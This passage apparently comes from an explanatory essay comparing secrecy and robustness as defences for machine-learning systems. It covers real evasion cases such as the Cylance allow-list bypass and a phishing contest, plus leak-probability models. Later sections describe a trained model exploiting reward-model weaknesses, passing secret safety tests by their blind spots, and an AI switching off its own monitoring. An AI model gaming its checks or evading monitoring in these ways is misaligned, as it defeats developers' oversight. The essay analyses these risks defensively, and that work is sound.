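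Raff and colleagues say in a 2025 version that their ratings describe the average company, but they recommend robust models after a theft of data or when a company ships the model to users who can take it apart. In the earlier version, they also make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. They advise everyone else to plan for robustness in the long term, because attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security.

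### What attackers have done so far

One argument for waiting is that criminals have rarely been caught using these methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They also studied a commercial phishing detector whose attackers mostly used simple image tricks. In one month the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 doubtful ones to human analysts. Among the 100 pages the researchers picked out as possibly adversarial, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20).

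Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out gradient methods, because they cannot tell from a finished page how the attacker made it. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker had found a perturbation that made the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, no analyst would have seen the page. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

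Two of their other cases concern how much a system reveals about its decisions. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven secret detectors, without changing how the pages looked. The detectors reported a probability of phishing after each attempt. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the winners needed only 320 queries for the 70 successes. The query count doesn't measure human effort. The winning pair took 42 days and relied on expert knowledge of web pages, while the fourth-place team used 9,982 queries, probably with an automated search.

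Facebook's defence against spam reveals much less to attackers. It checks in turn whether an action is automated, whether the account is genuine, whether the account behaves like a normal user's, and whether the content breaks the rules. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. The system may also respond differently to the same post on different occasions, or delay its response. The designs in the contest were secret too, but participants could tell from each answer whether they were getting closer.

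Raff and colleagues (2025) review eight of the best-documented incidents and demonstrations, and in most of them the attackers were researchers. In the largest theft, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes, not adversarial perturbations, to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required registration in person and a cryptographic key. They note that the researchers in the Proofpoint case evaded one model but did not attack the other parts of the email filter. All eight cases date from 2021 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about attackers who can ask an AI agent to do the difficult work.

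### How secrets get out

Concealment failed in one of those eight cases. The antivirus company Cylance combined a machine learning detector with a hidden list that prevented false alarms on known harmless programs. Researchers took the product apart, found the list, and added text from the harmless programs to malicious files. The detector then let these files through. Every home user had a copy of the product, so Cylance could not keep the list secret for long. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies in this case.

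In another case, a facial recognition company misconfigured a server and left its training data and code open to anyone on the internet. Getting them took no skill in machine learning. An attacker could then have trained close copies of the company's model and practised attacks on them.

A secret can also lose its value without leaking, because attackers share what they learn. *Claudini* gives some evidence that this sharing helps them, since its AI agents did significantly worse when the researchers withheld the library of published attack programs. Each published attack makes the next one easier to find, even for people who could not have invented the first.

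Secrecy may also change who finds a flaw first. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose which system to examine. Some would report a flaw, while others would exploit it and usually gain more. In the model, only closed systems take effort to examine. Suppose examining a closed system takes $5,000 worth of work and gives a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw first. A criminal who could sell the flaw for $50,000 expects to earn $10,000 and goes ahead. A researcher who would get a $10,000 reward expects $2,000 and looks elsewhere. Park and Park prove that, when there are enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to find the first flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

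This is consistent with the small benefit of concealment in the game by Fenaux and colleagues, which has no well-meaning researchers in it. The proof also assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free, and that they get the flaws they report fixed. A software company can usually repair a bug, but an adversarial picture is harder to deal with, because retraining the model on it can leave countless others that still work. Openness would probably have helped Cylance, whose problem was a specific list, more than it would help the owner of an ordinary image classifier.

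### A highly capable AI as the attacker

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers a different attacker. Developers often use one model to train or check another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the main model's answers. Training changes the main model to raise those scores. If some bad answers score well, training will tend to find them, even if the main model has no intent to deceive anyone.

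The essay rejects secrecy as the main protection for such checks. People have already carried out many successful attacks on models they could not see, and a more capable AI might be better at it. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat one superhuman version in 97% of games. Two other Go programs were only partly protected by their differences from KataGo. The opponent, which had never played them, won only about 3% of games against them, but a Go player on the team adapted its strategy after a few games and then often beat one of the two.

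A developer may unintentionally provide such repeated attempts. If an expensive new model fails a secret safety test, the company will probably adjust the training and run the test again rather than discard the model. After enough rounds, the model may pass because the test misses its particular weakness.

The paper still recommends some concealment: limiting what the main model can learn about the models that check it, not allowing it to query them, and keeping their results out of its training where possible. It also suggests using several different kinds of checks, so that one may give a warning when another fails. It subjectively rates the risk as high for a reward model and low to medium for a tool that only audits the main model, because training does not directly reward the main model for fooling the auditor.

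One objection is that if people keep rating new answers and the developer keeps updating the reward model, the reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answer the main model gives at the time. The developer then needs extra ratings to correct its weaknesses, which may be manageable. The disagreement is about whether the corrections arrive faster than training exposes new weaknesses, and whether people can recognise the bad answers at all. The essay has no measurements of either. The Go results come from a narrow game, but they show that a superhuman program can lose to a much weaker opponent that has studied it.

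### Conditions for relying on concealment

Let G be what concealment gains over an open defence while the secret holds, and C what it costs compared with the open defence once the secret is out. Concealment is worth it on average only if the probability of a leak is below

G / (G + C)

In the ImageNet game, keeping the choice of model secret gains the defender 0.34 points (G) if the choice doesn't leak. After a leak, the attacker always uses the matching surrogate, and the secret mixture's average error rate is 41.09%, 4.68 points higher than that of an openly deployed defended model. The defender should therefore keep the choice secret only if the chance of a leak is below about 7%.

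A greater benefit from secrecy can justify a greater risk of a leak. Under the worst transfer attack, PubDef was 19.8 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than an adversarially trained model, but an attacker who obtained its parameters would reduce its accuracy to zero. If the adversarially trained model kept 50% accuracy in a white-box attack (an assumed figure), PubDef would be the better choice as long as the chance of a leak was below 28%. The owner of a robust model can also keep its parameters private with little extra effort, and would lose much less accuracy if they leaked.

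The damage from a leak also depends on how quickly the owner can replace the secret. One person in the phishing contest had beaten all the detectors by day 12. Such an attack would work for 78 days if the operator changed the detectors every 90 days, but would never be ready in time if they changed every week. This assumes that the old attack fails against the new detectors, which retraining alone may not ensure. Attacks built on one copy of Magika still fooled a retrained copy 35% of the time. The attacker also keeps the skills learned from the first attack and will probably need fewer than 12 days the next time. Cylance had a harder problem, because it would have had to replace the list on every customer's computer.

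The number of attempts matters as much as the chance of success in each. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the operator detects and permanently blocks the attacker after a failed attempt with probability d. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

If s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5% and the operator never blocks anyone, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If the operator blocks the attacker after one failed attempt in five, the chance falls to 21%, and if it does so after half of them, to just under 10%. Concealment and detection therefore work well together, since concealment causes the failures that the operator can detect. The benefit is smaller if a blocked seller can open another account. It disappears if the attacker can practise on a private copy, because the operator never sees those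 failures.

How high a chance of a successful attack is acceptable depends on the stakes. An email provider that stops 95% of spam has prevented most of the harm, since each message that gets through does only a little. The marketplace has more to lose from a single gun that gets past its filter, so it would be worth giving up some accuracy on normal photographs for a filter that still works after its details leak. If one successful attack could let an AI system switch off its own monitoring, even a 5% chance would be far too high. Current robust models could not meet that standard either, as the best one in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking still gets about a quarter of attacked pictures wrong. In such a case the operator also has to limit what a fooled model can do, for example by giving no single model the power to turn the monitoring off.
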